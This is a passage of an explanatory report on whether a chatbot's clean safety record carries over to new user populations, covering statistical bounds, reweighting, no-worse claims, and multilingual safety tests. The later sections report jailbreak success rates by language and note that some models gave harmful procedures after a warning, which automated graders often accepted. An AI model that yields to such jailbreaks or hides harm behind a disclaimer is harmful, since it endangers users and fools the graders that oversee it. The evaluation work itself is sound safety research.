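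An assessor who knows something about where faults are likely to be can use a less pessimistic scale factor. In his earlier paper, Bishop treats every line of a program as equally likely to contain a fault and averages the ratios of new to old use over the lines. One of his examples is a program with an opening part and two branches, all of equal length. Testers send 99% of runs down one branch, but users split evenly between the two. The less-tested branch's share of runs grows fiftyfold, but it contains only a third of the code, so the bound grows about seventeenfold. This method is hard to apply to a language model, which has no separate lines of code for Swahili that anyone could count. If the company instead assumed that its three classes were equally likely to contain the fault, the scale factor would still be 300.

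### Reweighting the old conversations

Statisticians usually correct for a changed mix by importance weighting, which gives each old observation a weight equal to its class's new share divided by its old share. Pollsters do this when too few young people answer the telephone. Here each Swahili conversation would get a weight of 900 and each everyday English one a weight of about 1/12. Shimodaira's *Improving predictive inference under covariate shift by weighting the log-likelihood function* (2000), which introduced the term covariate shift, shows that these weights are best in large samples if the statistical model has the wrong form. In moderate samples, the best weights for such a model are a compromise between these and equal weights. If the model's form is right, it is better not to weight.

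With a clean record, importance weighting looks reassuring for a bad reason. A weighted sum of zeros is zero, so the corrected estimate is zero incidents in any market whatsoever. The change of mix shows up only in the uncertainty, which statisticians often summarise by an effective sample size:

effective sample size = 1 / (p₁²/n₁ + p₂²/n₂ + … + pₘ²/nₘ)

This is the number of observations from the new mix that would give an equally precise estimate of the failure rate, if the rate were about the same in every class. For the chatbot it is 1,235, fairly close to the 1,100 relevant conversations.

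An effective sample size is fine for describing how precise an average is, but it should not be used for a worst-case claim about rare failures. A formula that Ehrenberger proposed in 2013 amounts to putting it into the rule of three. In the example with 3,000 tests, the effective sample size is 498, which gives a bound of 6 per thousand, when the true bound is 40. (Bishop and Povyakalo print an even lower figure for Ehrenberger's formula, 2.07, apparently because they left out the factor of 3.) The formula's bound is too low because it squares each class's share of the new use. This makes little difference if the worst class makes up 90% of the new use, as Swahili does, but a worst class with a share of 10% counts for only a tenth of what it should. Mansour and colleagues prove a safe bound that uses the same sum, but it requires the square root of 3/498, which is 78 per thousand.

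Weighting also requires *overlap*, meaning that every class in the new mix occurs in the old one. The weight for a missing class would be its new share divided by zero. If researchers weight by continuous quantities such as age or income, the weights can grow without limit even when no group is entirely missing. *A review of domain adaptation without target labels* (2019) notes that a weighted classifier converges as data accumulate only if the average squared weight is finite. *Learning Bounds for Importance Weighting*, by Cortes, Mansour and Mohri, describes simple cases where weighting fails, and its guarantees need essentially the same condition.

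### Differences that weights cannot repair

Everything so far has assumed that the failure rate within each class is the same for old and new users. If the company can defend a limit on how much worse the new users fare within a class, the formula can include that limit. For instance, if Swahili speakers in the new market suffer incidents at most three times as often as those in the old record, the bound triples to 8.1 per thousand. But the figure of three would be hard to justify, since the record contains no incidents to compare. The next section covers the different calculation needed if the company believes the new users are probably no worse off.

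Rates can change even when users want the same thing. Zhao cites experiments by Sclar and colleagues that gave Meta's open model LLaMA-2-13B the same questions, formatted in different ways that didn't change their meaning. Its accuracy varied by up to 76 percentage points depending on the format. New users who phrase or format their requests differently may therefore get quite different results, even if their requests belong to the same class by topic and language. For this reason, Zhao wants assessors to model how often each form of a request occurs in each population, as well as how often people make the request.

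Some evidence suggests that weighting by recorded traits can leave much of the difference between populations uncorrected. Jin, Egami and Rothenhäusler (2024), in *Beyond Reweighting*, used two large projects in which laboratories repeated the same social-science experiments, with 680 studies at 65 sites. They took pairs of sites and predicted the result at the second using data from the first, adjusting for recorded traits such as age, gender, education and political views. Their 95% prediction intervals contained the actual result less than 95% of the time. In some cases the adjusted intervals did worse than intervals that ignored the difference between the sites, because the adjustment made researchers too confident. They also cite an analysis of welfare-to-work programmes in which differences in recorded traits explained less than a tenth of the discrepancies between sites.

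Jin and colleagues also measured both differences on a standard scale and found that the unexplained difference in results was usually no larger than the difference in recorded traits. So if two groups are similar in what a researcher has measured, she has some reason to think they are similar in what she hasn't, and she can use the measured difference to decide how much to widen her interval. They found that intervals built this way were reliable and much narrower than worst-case ones.

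The chatbot company can't rely on this pattern for its launch. The laboratories were all trying to run the same experiment on similar people, and differences arose for many small reasons. Jin and colleagues warn against applying the result when researchers deliberately recruit a different kind of participant, such as middle-aged people after a study of students. A launch in a new language is a bigger change than that. Their study also measured average effects, which hardly change if one user in a thousand reacts badly, whereas the company's safety claim is about those rare reactions.

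### What has to be assumed

Two general results state what a move between populations takes for granted. Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, proved one for classifiers, such as a spam filter trained on one group's email and then given to a new user. Leaving out a term for sampling error, it is

target error ≤ source error + ½ × divergence + λ

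The divergence measures how different the source and target inputs are. Engineers estimate it by training a program to tell the two apart. If the program does no better than chance, the divergence is close to zero, and if it is always right, the divergence is at its maximum of 2. Engineers don't need to know which inputs led to errors, so a company could do this with unlabelled logs from both markets.

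The last term, λ, is the lowest combined error that any single rule can achieve on the two populations. Suppose 10% of everyone's email consists of newsletters, which the old users regard as spam and the new user wants to read. The inputs are identical, so the divergence is zero. A filter that misclassified 1% of the old users' email, but none of the newsletters, will misclassify 11% of the new user's. Any rule must misclassify each newsletter for either the old users or the new one, so λ is at least 10%. Measuring λ requires knowing the correct classification of some target inputs. The same kind of difference made the diet advice that was safe for most people dangerous for a girl recovering from anorexia, and comparing the questions people type would not reveal it.

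The formula is of little practical use for rare failures because it adds half the divergence to the original error rate. A program can tell English from Swahili almost perfectly, so half the divergence between them is about 1 and the target error could be anything up to 100%. Even a shift that moves 1% of use into a different class can add 1%, or 10,000 per million, to a bound that started at 3 per million. The scale factor multiplies the old bound instead, so it preserves much more of a very good record as long as every class has some trials. If a class has no trials, Bishop and Povyakalo's bound also has to add that class's whole share of use.

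Pearl and Bareinboim start from causes instead of error rates. Their "selection diagram" has arrows from causes to effects and a mark wherever the two populations may differ in how something comes about. The company might draw arrows to "incident" from the user's language, topic and state of health. If the only mark is at language, reweighting by language is enough. If health is marked too, the company also needs to know the users' health, which its logs don't contain. A mark at "incident" would mean that the same conversation with the same kind of user can end differently in the two groups, perhaps because one group's country has no crisis line for the chatbot to refer people to. The old rates then don't transfer, and the company has to measure new ones.

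Each missing mark is an assumption that some mechanism is the same in both populations. Under Pearl and Bareinboim's formal condition, a result is transportable if algebraic rules can rewrite it so that everything specific to the new population can be learned by observation there, without a new experiment. If every mechanism is marked, the old study contributes nothing. As in the language proficiency example, we can't tell from data alone where the marks belong. Pearl and Bareinboim remark that researchers prefer "to declare threats in public and make assumptions in private", and a drawing at least shows critics which specific assumptions they can dispute.

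In one of their examples, doctors know how a drug's benefit depends on patients' cholesterol, but the drug also changes cholesterol, and does so differently in the new population. Weighting by the cholesterol levels of that whole population would be wrong. If the populations differ only in how cholesterol responds to the drug, the correct weights are the shares of people at each cholesterol level among those in the new population who take the drug. The same problem arises when a company sorts conversations by something the chatbot itself influences, such as how much users have come to depend on it. The company needs the shares at each level of dependence among new users who have used the chatbot, which no survey before the launch can supply.

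### Choosing the classes

The bound depends heavily on how the company sorts its conversations. The table uses the same record and the same new market for each way of sorting, and assumes that the earlier Swahili users never mentioned a crisis.

| How the company sorts | Scale factor | Upper bound per million |
|---|---|---|
| Everything in one class | 1 | 3 |
| By topic (everyday or crisis) | 1.9 | 5.7 |
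| By language | 900 | 2,700 |
| By language and topic | no limit, one class is empty | 21,000 |

Splitting a class can never lower the scale factor, because the ratio for the whole class is an average of the ratios for its parts. A company that wants a low bound therefore has an incentive to use coarse classes, and classes that are coarse enough can hide almost any change in the mix of users.

*More Agents, More Reliable?* gives the sensible rule that the inputs in a class should be exchangeable in difficulty. That is, before seeing the results, the assessor should have no reason to expect one input to fail rather than another. She should split classes by whatever predicts difficulty, such as the type of task. For a chatbot trained mostly on English, that clearly includes language. Splitting by something that doesn't predict difficulty, such as the user's favourite colour, would only leave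 less data in each class.

Many traits might predict difficulty. The textbook *A First Course in Causal Inference* (2023) explains that in medical and social research, recording more traits makes it more plausible that people who match on all of them are comparable, but less likely that both groups contain such people. Suppose users differ in ten independent yes-or-no traits, each found in half of the old users and 90% of the new ones. The scale factor is 1.8 for one trait and 1.8¹⁰, or 357, for all ten. For twenty traits it is about 127,000, which makes a million conversations equivalent to about eight relevant ones. *Effective Sample Size, Dimensionality, and Generalization in Covariate Shift Adaptation* (Maia Polo and Vicente, 2020) cites earlier research that found small effective sample sizes to be more common when there are many variables.

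In *Overlap in observational studies with high-dimensional covariates*, D'Amour, Ding and colleagues (2017) showed that if two groups overlap on a large number of traits, they must be nearly balanced in the average trait. Researchers who assume overlap with a long list of traits are therefore assuming, often without noticing, that the groups were very similar to begin with.

If the classes are made as narrow as possible, every conversation is its own class. No conversation in the old record recurs exactly, so the assumption that failure rates within classes stay the same can't be wrong, but it is also useless. Ben-David, Luu and colleagues (2010) give an example with points on a line in *Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation*. The source is the odd-numbered points, all labelled 0, and the target is the even-numbered points, all labelled 1. No point belongs to both, so no label changes,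 and the two sets are spread along the line almost identically. Yet a rule that is perfect on the source gets practically every target point wrong. Ben-David and colleagues prove that even when labels don't change and the inputs are similar, no method can guarantee success without some labelled examples from the target.

As a middle course, an assessor can use fine classes but estimate the failure rates of small ones partly from the data on large ones, which statisticians call partial pooling. Zhao recommends this for small groups of users because it makes their estimates more stable while preserving differences between groups. How much the data from one class should affect the estimate for another depends on how similar the assessor believes their failure rates to be, and with no incidents in any class, the data provide little evidence about that. Zhao would judge a set of classes by whether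 it helps predict what happens in later use. A company with a clean record has no incidents to predict, so it would have to test its classes on milder failures that do occur, such as wrong answers or needless refusals, and hope that serious incidents follow the same pattern.

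## Can confidence that the new users pose no greater risk make the old record count?

The bound of 2,700 incidents per million for the new market is so high because it allows for everything that the record doesn't rule out. Many companies are more optimistic about a launch, perhaps because they expect the new users to make easier requests. A *no-worse claim* is the belief, held with a stated probability, that the failure rate in the target population is no higher than in the source population. Engineers have long made such claims informally, for example when French railways change a safety system. Littlewood, Salako and colleagues were apparently the first to express one mathematically and ask how much it adds to a clean record, in *On Reliability Assessment When a Software-based System Is Replaced* (2020).

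### Does a small change void the record?

Peter Ladkin, whose strict conditions for the rule of three came up earlier, thinks such beliefs can't make the old record count. In a book chapter, *Littlewood and Rushby’s Approach Through Specialist Architecture*, he firmly rejects the idea that engineers who can't show that past and future use are identical may relax this condition somewhat and accept a little less confidence. Software has many points where a tiny difference in the input sends the program down another path, so a slight change in use can change its behaviour a great deal.

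Salako, Strigini and Zhao (2021) call an all-or-nothing rule of this kind "too Draconian" in *Conservative Confidence Bounds in Safety, from Generalised Claims of Improvement*. They agree that after a change the old record is no longer a sample of the process the assessor wants to predict. A small change can also ruin a system's reliability, but they think this is rare. The old record is therefore only a little less relevant, and the hard part is calculating how much less.

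Some of this dispute disappears if we separate a program's behaviour on one input from its failure rate. The behaviour can change abruptly, but the failure rate is an average over all use, so a change in 1% of use can raise it by at most one percentage point. That is still far too much for a company whose bound was 3 per million. The rest of the dispute is about how often small changes do serious harm, which is a question of fact. Salako and colleagues give no figures for this, and a launch in a new language is not a small change.

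### Two unknown failure rates

Salako and colleagues use conservative Bayesian inference, the same worst-case method that Strigini and Povyakalo applied to possibly fault-free software. The method is easiest to follow with a single failure rate, as in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, where Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020) apply it to a self-driving car whose designers want it to be a hundred times safer than human drivers. Before any road tests, the assessor is 90% confident that the car meets this goal. She wants to become 95% confident that it is at least as safe as a human driver, with no more than about one fatal event per hundred million miles.

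She hasn't said how her 90% is spread over the rates that meet the goal, or how the other 10% is spread over the rest. The method chooses the least favourable spread. It puts the whole 90% exactly at the goal and the whole 10% just above the human rate, where a clean record has most difficulty exposing it. If θ is the prior confidence in the goal, ε the goal, p the required rate and n the number of clean miles, her confidence is at least

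θ(1 − ε)^n / [θ(1 − ε)^n + (1 − θ)(1 − p)^n]

The car then needs 69 million clean miles, compared with 275 million under the rule of three. If the prior confidence were only 10%, it would need 476 million.

Suppose the car has driven those 69 million miles in one city, A, and the company now wants to operate in another, B. There are two unknown failure rates, X_A and X_B, and the no-worse claim is

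P(X_B ≤ X_A) = φ

If φ is 100%, a mile in A counts as a mile in B, and the car needs no further testing. At 99%, the car needs another 19 million clean miles in B. At 80%, it needs about 170 million, far more than A needed with no earlier record. Zhao and colleagues explain that the assessor had strong prior confidence that the car would meet its goal in A, but for B she has only the comparison with A. If φ is 10% or less, the worst-case confidence is zero, no matter how far the car drives in either city.

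An assessor who is certain that B is no worse than A might use her beliefs about A's failure rate as her starting beliefs about B's. Littlewood and colleagues showed that this is optimistic, although it looks cautious. For example, suppose she thinks there is a 90% chance that a product never fails in A and a 10% chance that it always fails there. If she applies these beliefs to B, a single clean trial in B would make her certain that it never fails there. But a product that always fails in A might fail in B only once in a thousand trials, which would make the fault much harder to detect. After a thousand clean trials in B, there would still be a 4% chance that the product is faulty.

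### When a longer record lowers confidence

Salako and colleagues then gave the assessor the same prior confidence in both populations. This example uses their formula, with the assessor's beliefs scaled from cars to the chatbot. For each group of users, the assessor is 90% sure that the failure rate is at most 0.1 per million conversations. She is also 95% sure that the new users' rate is no higher than the old users'. Nobody in the new market has used the chatbot yet, and she wants to know whether the new users' rate is below 10 per million.

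The table shows the least favourable beliefs that fit these statements, and how those beliefs change as the number of clean conversations with the old users grows.

| Old users' failure rate | New users' failure rate | Before any use | After 1 clean conversation | After 1 million | After 100 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 per million | 0.1 per million | 85% | 89.5% | 93.9% | 0.1% |
| Zero | Just over 10 per million | 5% | 5.3% | 6.1% | 99.9% |
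| Just over 10 per million | Just over 10 per million | 5% | 5.3% | 0% | 0% |
| Fails every time | 0.1 per million | 5% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| **Confidence that the new users' rate is low enough** | | **90%** | **89.5%** | **93.9%** | **0.1%** |

The first clean conversation lowers confidence slightly, because it rules out the possibility that the chatbot always fails the old users but serves the new ones well. The next few hundred thousand raise it, because they make it unlikely that both groups have a rate above 10 per million. Confidence peaks at 94.1% after about 460,000 conversations, then falls, because tens of millions of conversations without an incident would be unlikely even at a rate of 0.1 per million. This eventually leaves the assessor with the possibility that the chatbot is perfect for the old users but not good enough for the new ones.

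A long clean record would not convince anyone of this. Salako and colleagues expect readers to object, but they point out that nothing the assessor has said rules it out. They advise her to check whether she left out something relevant that she knows, and they warn her not to pick whichever form of the claim gives the best result.

A milder version of the effect is reasonable. Suppose the 95% comes from past pairs of markets, because the later market was no worse than the earlier one in 95% of them. If the earlier market turns out to be exceptionally safe, the later one is less likely to match it, much as the student with the best marks in one exam will probably do a little worse in the next.

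### No worse, whatever the old rate is

Aghazadeh Chakherlou, Salako and Strigini (2022), in *Arguing safety of an improved autonomous vehicle from safe operation*, remove the odd result by giving the claim a stronger reading. The assessor must now assign probability φ to B's failure rate being no higher than A's, whatever A's true rate is. If φ is 95%, she would still be 95% sure that B's rate was no higher even if she learned that A's was practically zero.

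This stronger reading suits a system to which engineers have added an independent safety monitor. However often the old version failed, the new one should fail only on inputs where the old one would also have failed, unless there is a mistake in the design or the analysis. It does not suit a replacement that the assessor trusts only because its makers used better methods. She knows that products made that way are usually at least as good as older ones, but she can infer less from this when the old product was exceptionally good.

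Under the stronger reading, more clean experience in A always helps, but only up to a limit. If φ is higher than θ, then as A's record grows, the guaranteed confidence in B approaches

φ(1 − ε)^n / [φ(1 − ε)^n + (1 − φ)(1 − p)^n]

where n now counts clean trials in B. This is the formula for a single failure rate with φ in place of θ. An endless clean record in A therefore raises the assessor's starting confidence in B from θ to φ and does nothing else. With no experience in B, n is zero and the confidence can't exceed φ, however long A's record is.

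In the chatbot example, the old market's record can raise this confidence from 90% to 95% at most. About 75,000 clean conversations in the new market would do the same. To reach 99% confidence, the company would need about 167,000 clean conversations in the new market if the old record were endless, and 242,000 if there were no old record.

Aghazadeh Chakherlou (2024), in *A Contribution to Probabilistic Dependability Assessment*, notes that existing guidelines let engineers use evidence from before a change but don't specify how much weight to give it. The formula limits that weight according to how good the comparison between A and B is. Only better reasons for φ can raise the limit, however much more traffic comes from the old users.

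These percentages also depend on the 90% that the assessor initially assumed for the new users, which would be hard to defend for a language that the chatbot's makers have barely tested. Without such beliefs, the company has only the earlier bound of 2,700 per million.

### From winter to summer

*Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao, August 2026) applies the method with more modest targets to a self-driving car that has a clean record from autumn and winter and will now drive in the same city in spring and summer. The paper counts exposure in scenarios, which are short sequences of traffic events. The assessor is 80% confident, for each season, that the car fails in at most one scenario in 10,000, and she wants to show that it fails in at most one in 1,000 in summer. She sets φ at 90% because difficult scenarios, such as those with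 rain or poor visibility, make up 14% of winter driving but only 9% of summer driving.

The car has already completed 200 clean scenarios in summer. In the paper, the assessor's confidence is 0.844 without any winter record and about 0.899 with 1,000 clean winter scenarios. The paper estimates that those 1,000 are worth about 120 summer scenarios, so it takes roughly eight old winter scenarios to replace one new summer one.

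The paper's two confidence figures, 0.844 without the winter record and 0.899 with it, look too high. For the same beliefs, the formula that Salako and colleagues proved gives 0.827 and 0.847. This smaller gain is worth about 160 summer scenarios, which is fairly close to the paper's estimate of 120, while the paper's larger gain would be worth about 550. The paper also describes confidence as levelling off as the winter record grows, which happens under the stronger reading of the claim, although the paper states the weaker one. The exchange rate of six or eight to one is therefore more believable than the confidence figures.

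The car in this example moves from a harder environment to an easier one, but many companies expand in the opposite direction. If the car had a clean summer record and faced its first winter, the same weather data would count against a no-worse claim. The company would have to use the scale factor instead, which is 14/9 (about 1.6) if each kind of scenario is equally dangerous in both seasons.

### What could justify φ for new users

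A φ of 90% can't be calculated from 14% and 9%. Salako and colleagues give an example of an argument that could support such a figure. Engineers test a system on the same types of demand it will meet in real use, but with a larger share of the types known to cause failures. If the failure rate within each type stays the same, the overall rate, which is a weighted sum of those rates, can't be higher in real use than in the tests, whatever the individual rates are. Doubt remains about whether the engineers identified the hard types correctly and whether the rates within types are the same.

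A chatbot company could make this argument if its old users were the general public, including teenagers, people in crisis and people who try to break chatbots, and its new users were accountants who speak the same language. The argument wouldn't work for the Swahili launch, because the chatbot was trained mostly on English and an honest assessor would probably put φ well below 50%.

If the assessor had no idea which of two markets was safer, φ would be about 50% by symmetry, which is too low to help. Salako and colleagues found that, under the weaker reading, φ affects the guaranteed confidence only if it exceeds θ. So the assessor must be surer of the comparison between the two groups than she already is that each group is safe.

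A new safety filter also gives less support than it seems to for the claim that the chatbot is no riskier for Swahili speakers than for the old users. The filter may well reduce the risk to Swahili speakers, but they could still face more risk than the old users if the gap between the two groups was large enough before the filter was added.

Even a high φ doesn't limit how high the new failure rate could be if the claim is false. Littlewood and colleagues consider the extreme case where the assessor knows the old failure rate exactly. If she is 95% sure that the new rate is no higher, the average failure rate she should allow for in the new market is still just over 5%, or 50,000 per million, because if she is wrong the product might fail every time. A few clean trials in the new market would rule out a failure rate that extreme, which no amount of use in the old market could do.

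Salako and colleagues suggest estimating φ from how often similar changes in the past made things worse. A company that has launched in several markets has some history of this kind.

### Several earlier launches

Suppose the company has launched its chatbot in ten countries without an incident and wants to know how often a new market turns out to be a bad one. Each country counts as one trial, however many conversations took place there. The exact upper bound for ten clean trials is about 26%, so this record is still compatible with a quarter of all markets being bad. The company would need 59 clean launches to bring the bound below 5%.

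This calculation assumes that nobody could have said beforehand which markets were more likely to cause trouble. Companies usually launch first where they expect the fewest problems, so the eleventh market may well be harder than the first ten. Trouble must also have been detectable at each launch. If the company detects a bad market only half the time, perhaps because it has few local reviewers, ten clean launches are compatible with 52% of markets being bad. Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues (2018), in *Conservative Claims for the Probability of Perfection of a Software-based System*, describe the same difficulty with earlier software products, where an assessor knows which ones have not failed so far but never learns for certain which were free of faults.

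Counting launches ignores how much use each market had. Partial pooling accounts for both the number of launches and the amount of use. It treats each market's failure rate as a draw from a common distribution, which describes how much markets differ. The assessor estimates this distribution from the old records and uses it to forecast the failure rate in a market that has no record yet. As the new market builds its own record, she relies more on that record.

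Littlewood and Wright (1995), in *A Bayesian Model that Combines Disparate Evidence for the Quantitative Assessment*, tried this with software products. Three earlier products had each handled ten million demands without a failure, and the assessor wanted to know whether a fourth would do the same. Under a range of vague starting beliefs, the probability was between 3% and 10% before she saw any records and 75% after she saw the three clean ones. If the fourth product had instead handled ten million demands without a failure itself, the probability that it would handle another ten million without one was 94 to 96%. With both kinds of evidence, it was 98 to 99%.

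Littlewood and Wright conclude that other products' records help only modestly. A rise from 10% to 75% is not small, but a one-in-four chance of failure is far too high for a safety system. The result also depends on their assumptions, which excluded the belief that all products are almost equally reliable. Under that belief, one product's record would be most informative about another. At the opposite extreme, they considered an assessor who already knew exactly how much products vary. The three clean records did not change her forecast, because she had nothing left to learn from them about products in general.

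A year later, they extended the model to one product in several environments. Littlewood and Wright (1996), in *Reliability Prediction of a Software Product Using Testing Data from other Products*, stress that the similarity between environments is hardest to estimate, because that takes data from many of them. Engineers tend to have a lot of data from only a few.

In the simplest version of their model, each market is either good, with no incidents ever, or bad, with 10 incidents per million conversations. The assessor starts by considering every possible share of good markets equally likely, so the next market has a 50% chance of being good. The table shows how this chance changes after ten million clean conversations, depending on how many markets they came from.

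| Number of earlier markets | Clean conversations in each | Chance that the next market is good |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 million | 67% |
| 10 | 1 million | 92% |
| 100 | 100,000 | 98% |

The forecast from a hundred markets is still the best of the three, even though more than a third of the bad markets would have no incident in their 100,000 conversations. The company planning its Swahili launch has only one earlier market. Even if the two markets were comparable, the million clean conversations in the first would give the next a 67% chance of being good, and a billion would not raise that chance.

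## Do models that pass safety tests with one group pass them with another?

Claiming that a model is no less safe with one group of users than with another requires evidence comparing the two, and a clean record contains no failures to compare. Safety testers try to provoke failures by sending a model requests that it should refuse or handle with care. They count the bad answers, and can then repeat the test in another language or for another kind of user. Most testers have used only English. *XL-SafetyBench* (Choi, Kim and colleagues, 2026) cites a survey of nearly 300 publications on the safety of language models, more than 90% of which cover only English.

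### Ten languages, two models

In the months before February 2025, government bodies from Singapore, Japan, Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Kenya, South Korea and the United Kingdom tested two models in ten languages. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) describes the exercise, which Singapore's AI Safety Institute led. The models were Mistral Large and Google's Gemma 2, which anyone can download. The published results don't show which model is which.

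The full test had 699 prompts, and translating it into nine languages produced over 6,000 new ones, though some languages had only part of the set. Just over a third of the prompts were jailbreaks, which are attempts to make a model ignore its instructions. The rest were about privacy, intellectual property, violent crime and non-violent crime, along with some harmless questions.

People who knew each language then judged the answers. On average across the languages, they accepted 85.1% of one model's answers and 73.7% of the other's. The acceptance rate was usually slightly higher in English, and no language was more than about 10 to 15 points below it.

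Models can have similar average scores in two languages and still be less safe in one of them for some users, because the size of the gap depends on what users ask. In French, both models scored within about one point of their English results overall, but they did six to eight points better on one set of questions about private information and eight to ten points worse on jailbreaks. The French version would therefore be less safe than the English one in a market where many users attempt jailbreaks, but might be safer where many users ask for other people's private information.

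Jailbreaks also worked more often in Japanese and Korean than in English. Against one model, they succeeded 63.7% of the time in Japanese and 26.3% in English. Against the other, the rates were 33% in Japanese and 23% in English. South Korea's reviewers counted 98 attacks that worked only in Korean and 29 that worked only in English.

In Swahili, the language of the chatbot company's new market, the two models differed by up to 31 points within a single category of harm. That is about twice the largest overall gap between English and any other language, so the company can't predict much about its model's safety from its new users' language alone and needs results for the model itself.

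Kenya's reviewers saw some Swahili answers that gave part of a harmful procedure before pointing out that it was illegal. Other answers switched into English or responded to a different question. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026), a study of AI evaluation projects in Africa, rates the exercise's methods as rigorous. But it notes that Kenya did not choose the models or the measures, and worked from output that Singapore had generated. The prompts are public, though, so others can repeat the test on a model of their choice.

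When reviewers accepted an answer in one language and rejected its counterpart in the other, the answers themselves differed in more than 80% of cases. For example, someone asked how to deal with a neighbour who was making unlicensed firearms. The English answer was to keep away and report it to the authorities, while the Farsi answer was to talk to the neighbour.

Poor command of a language can also make a model look safe. Many Telugu answers counted as harmless because they had nothing to do with the question, and some were barely readable. Canada's reviewer suggests that a model nobody has tested rigorously in Telugu should mostly reply that it doesn't understand. Sometimes the translation causes the difference. An English prompt about forging handwriting became a Malay prompt about copying it, which sounds much more innocent.

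### What automated graders miss

Companies can't pay people to read every test answer in every language, so they usually have another language model grade the answers. In the joint exercise, the grader's labels differed from the human ones for 18.9% of answers in Japanese, 15.0% in Telugu, 10.6% in Mandarin, 8.9% in Farsi, 8.3% in French and 6.7% in Korean. They differed for 5% or less in English, Cantonese, Malay and Swahili. A lack of online text doesn't fully explain these differences, because Swahili has less of it than Japanese but had a lower rate of disagreement.

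These disagreements were more serious in Japanese than in French. In French, the grader and the humans agreed 97% of the time on whether an answer was acceptable, and disagreed more often about whether it counted as a refusal. In one Japanese set of 400 answers from each model, the grader missed 40 of the 81 answers that humans found unacceptable from the first model, and 19 of the 30 from the second. It never rejected an answer that the humans had accepted. Someone relying on the grader would have reported that 10% and 3% of the answers were unacceptable, instead of the 20% and 7.5% that humans found.

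The grader and the humans disagreed most often because an answer opened with a warning but then gave the harmful information. The grader often counted the warning as sufficient.

This also distorts comparisons between languages. Suppose a grader catches half of the unacceptable answers in Japanese and 90% of those in English. A model that fails on 18% of Japanese prompts and 10% of English ones will appear to fail on 9% of prompts in each language. Differences in detection rate between markets distort a clean record in the same way.

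The human labels also have problems. Most languages had only a few reviewers, and in South Korea four reviewers often disagreed with one another and sometimes with their own earlier decisions. The Japanese reviewers could see the grader's verdict and the name of the model. Seeing the verdict probably swayed them towards it, so the grader is probably less accurate than these figures suggest. *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (2026) describes a later exercise on AI agents, which carry out tasks instead of just answering questions. For that exercise, the institutes used two graders and translated the graders' instructions into the language of the task to see whether that changed their reasoning.

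### Weak models, hard languages and odd prompts

A model's failure rate on safety tests in Swahili can have several causes at once. The model may be weak in general or only in Swahili, Swahili may be hard for every model, and a prompt's meaning may change in translation. *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?* (Zhang, Patel and colleagues, 2026) separates these causes using item response theory, which exam designers use to distinguish a pupil's ability from the difficulty of the questions.

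They took 315 prompts from an existing collection of jailbreaks, in ten languages, and sent each one ten times to 61 model configurations. These were 16 models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, xAI and DeepSeek, most of them at four settings that control how random the answers are. This produced 1.9 million answers, to which Zhang and colleagues fitted the formula

chance of a safe answer = σ(α × [(θ + δ) − (β + γ + τ)])

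The function σ turns any number into a probability, with zero becoming 50%. In the first bracket, which describes the model, θ is its general robustness and δ is how much more or less robust it is in this language than in English. In the second, which describes the prompt, β is its difficulty in English, γ is the difficulty the language adds for every model, and τ is the difficulty this prompt adds in this language. The number α is large for prompts that sharply separate robust models from weak ones. In English, δ, γ and τ are zero by definition.

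For example, if α is 1, θ is 3 and β is 0, the model answers safely 95% of the time in English. In a language with a γ of 0.5, on a prompt with a τ of 0.5, it answers safely 88% of the time, so the failure rate rises from 5% to 12%.

The terms can be told apart because every configuration answered the same prompts in all ten languages. If only one model does badly in Swahili, the formula fits best with a negative δ for that model. If every model does badly on one Swahili prompt, the formula fits best with a high τ for that prompt. Zhang and colleagues also needed a common scale, so they used 40 prompts that behaved much the same in every language.

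Surprisingly, 22 of the 61 configurations were least safe in English. These included every configuration of xAI's Grok and of DeepSeek's model, and two of the five configurations of Anthropic's Claude. Jailbreaks succeeded against Grok 22.0% of the time in English and 12.3% in Bengali. OpenAI's models followed the expected pattern and often did worst in Swahili or Javanese. Misunderstanding seems to explain little of Grok's better results in smaller languages, since only 2.2% of its answers showed signs of it and correcting for them made little difference.

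Different settings of one model give similar results, so it is fairer to count models than settings. Six of the 16 models did worst in English, so they did no worse in Swahili. If the chatbot company knew nothing else about its model, it could estimate a probability of 37.5% or more that the model resists jailbreaks at least as well in Swahili as in English. The real figure could be higher, because some of the other ten models may have done worst in a third language and no worse in Swahili than in English, but this is still a poor basis for claiming that the company's model is no worse in Swahili.

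On a second collection of prompts, 22 of 53 configurations did worst in English, but the list was different, with eight of OpenAI's configurations joining it and eight of Grok's dropping out. A tester's choice of prompts can therefore lead them to misjudge both the size and the direction of the gap between English and other languages.

The effect of language also varied by prompt. After allowing for each language's overall effect, 44% of prompts were harder in Javanese than in English and 34% were harder in Swahili, compared with 17 to 27% in the other seven languages. The largest gaps tended to be on prompts about physical things such as theft and weapons, while prompts about discrimination had smaller gaps.

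Translation quality explained only about 1% of this variation, although a few mistakes had large effects. In one translation, "hot-wire a car" became "warm a car". Native speakers also looked at 30 perfectly translated prompts with unusually large gaps, and suspected a cultural or conceptual mismatch in 12. An American racial slur, for instance, may mean little to a reader in Thailand. A sample of 30 prompts is too small to do more than suggest possible causes.

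Models that refused one kind of harmful request usually refused the others, though this pattern was less clear in the second collection of prompts than in the first. Zhang and colleagues also left out one language at a time and predicted its results from the other nine. Given one safe and one unsafe answer in the omitted language, their formula rated the safe one as more likely to be safe 87.5% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

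Results in old languages are therefore useful evidence about a new one. But this measure reflects only how well a forecast ranks the answers, so a forecast could score perfectly and still be wrong by a factor of ten about how many of them are unsafe.

Answers in less common languages also varied more from one attempt to the next, so the joint exercise's single run per language is less reliable for Swahili than for English. The grader's judgments also call for some caution. Zhang and colleagues compared them with those of two human evaluators on 30 answers in each language, and all three agreed on every Swahili answer. But both evaluators had co-written the paper, and for most languages, including Swahili, the check relied on Google Translate.

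### Twelve South Asian languages

*IndicSafe* (Pattnayak and Chowdhuri, 2026) tested ten models in 12 South Asian languages, including Hindi, Bengali, Odia and Nepali. Researchers who knew the region wrote 500 prompts in English, 125 of them harmless, on topics such as caste, religion, health and politics. Native speakers translated the prompts, and OpenAI's GPT-4o labelled each answer as safe, unsafe, a refusal or ambiguous.

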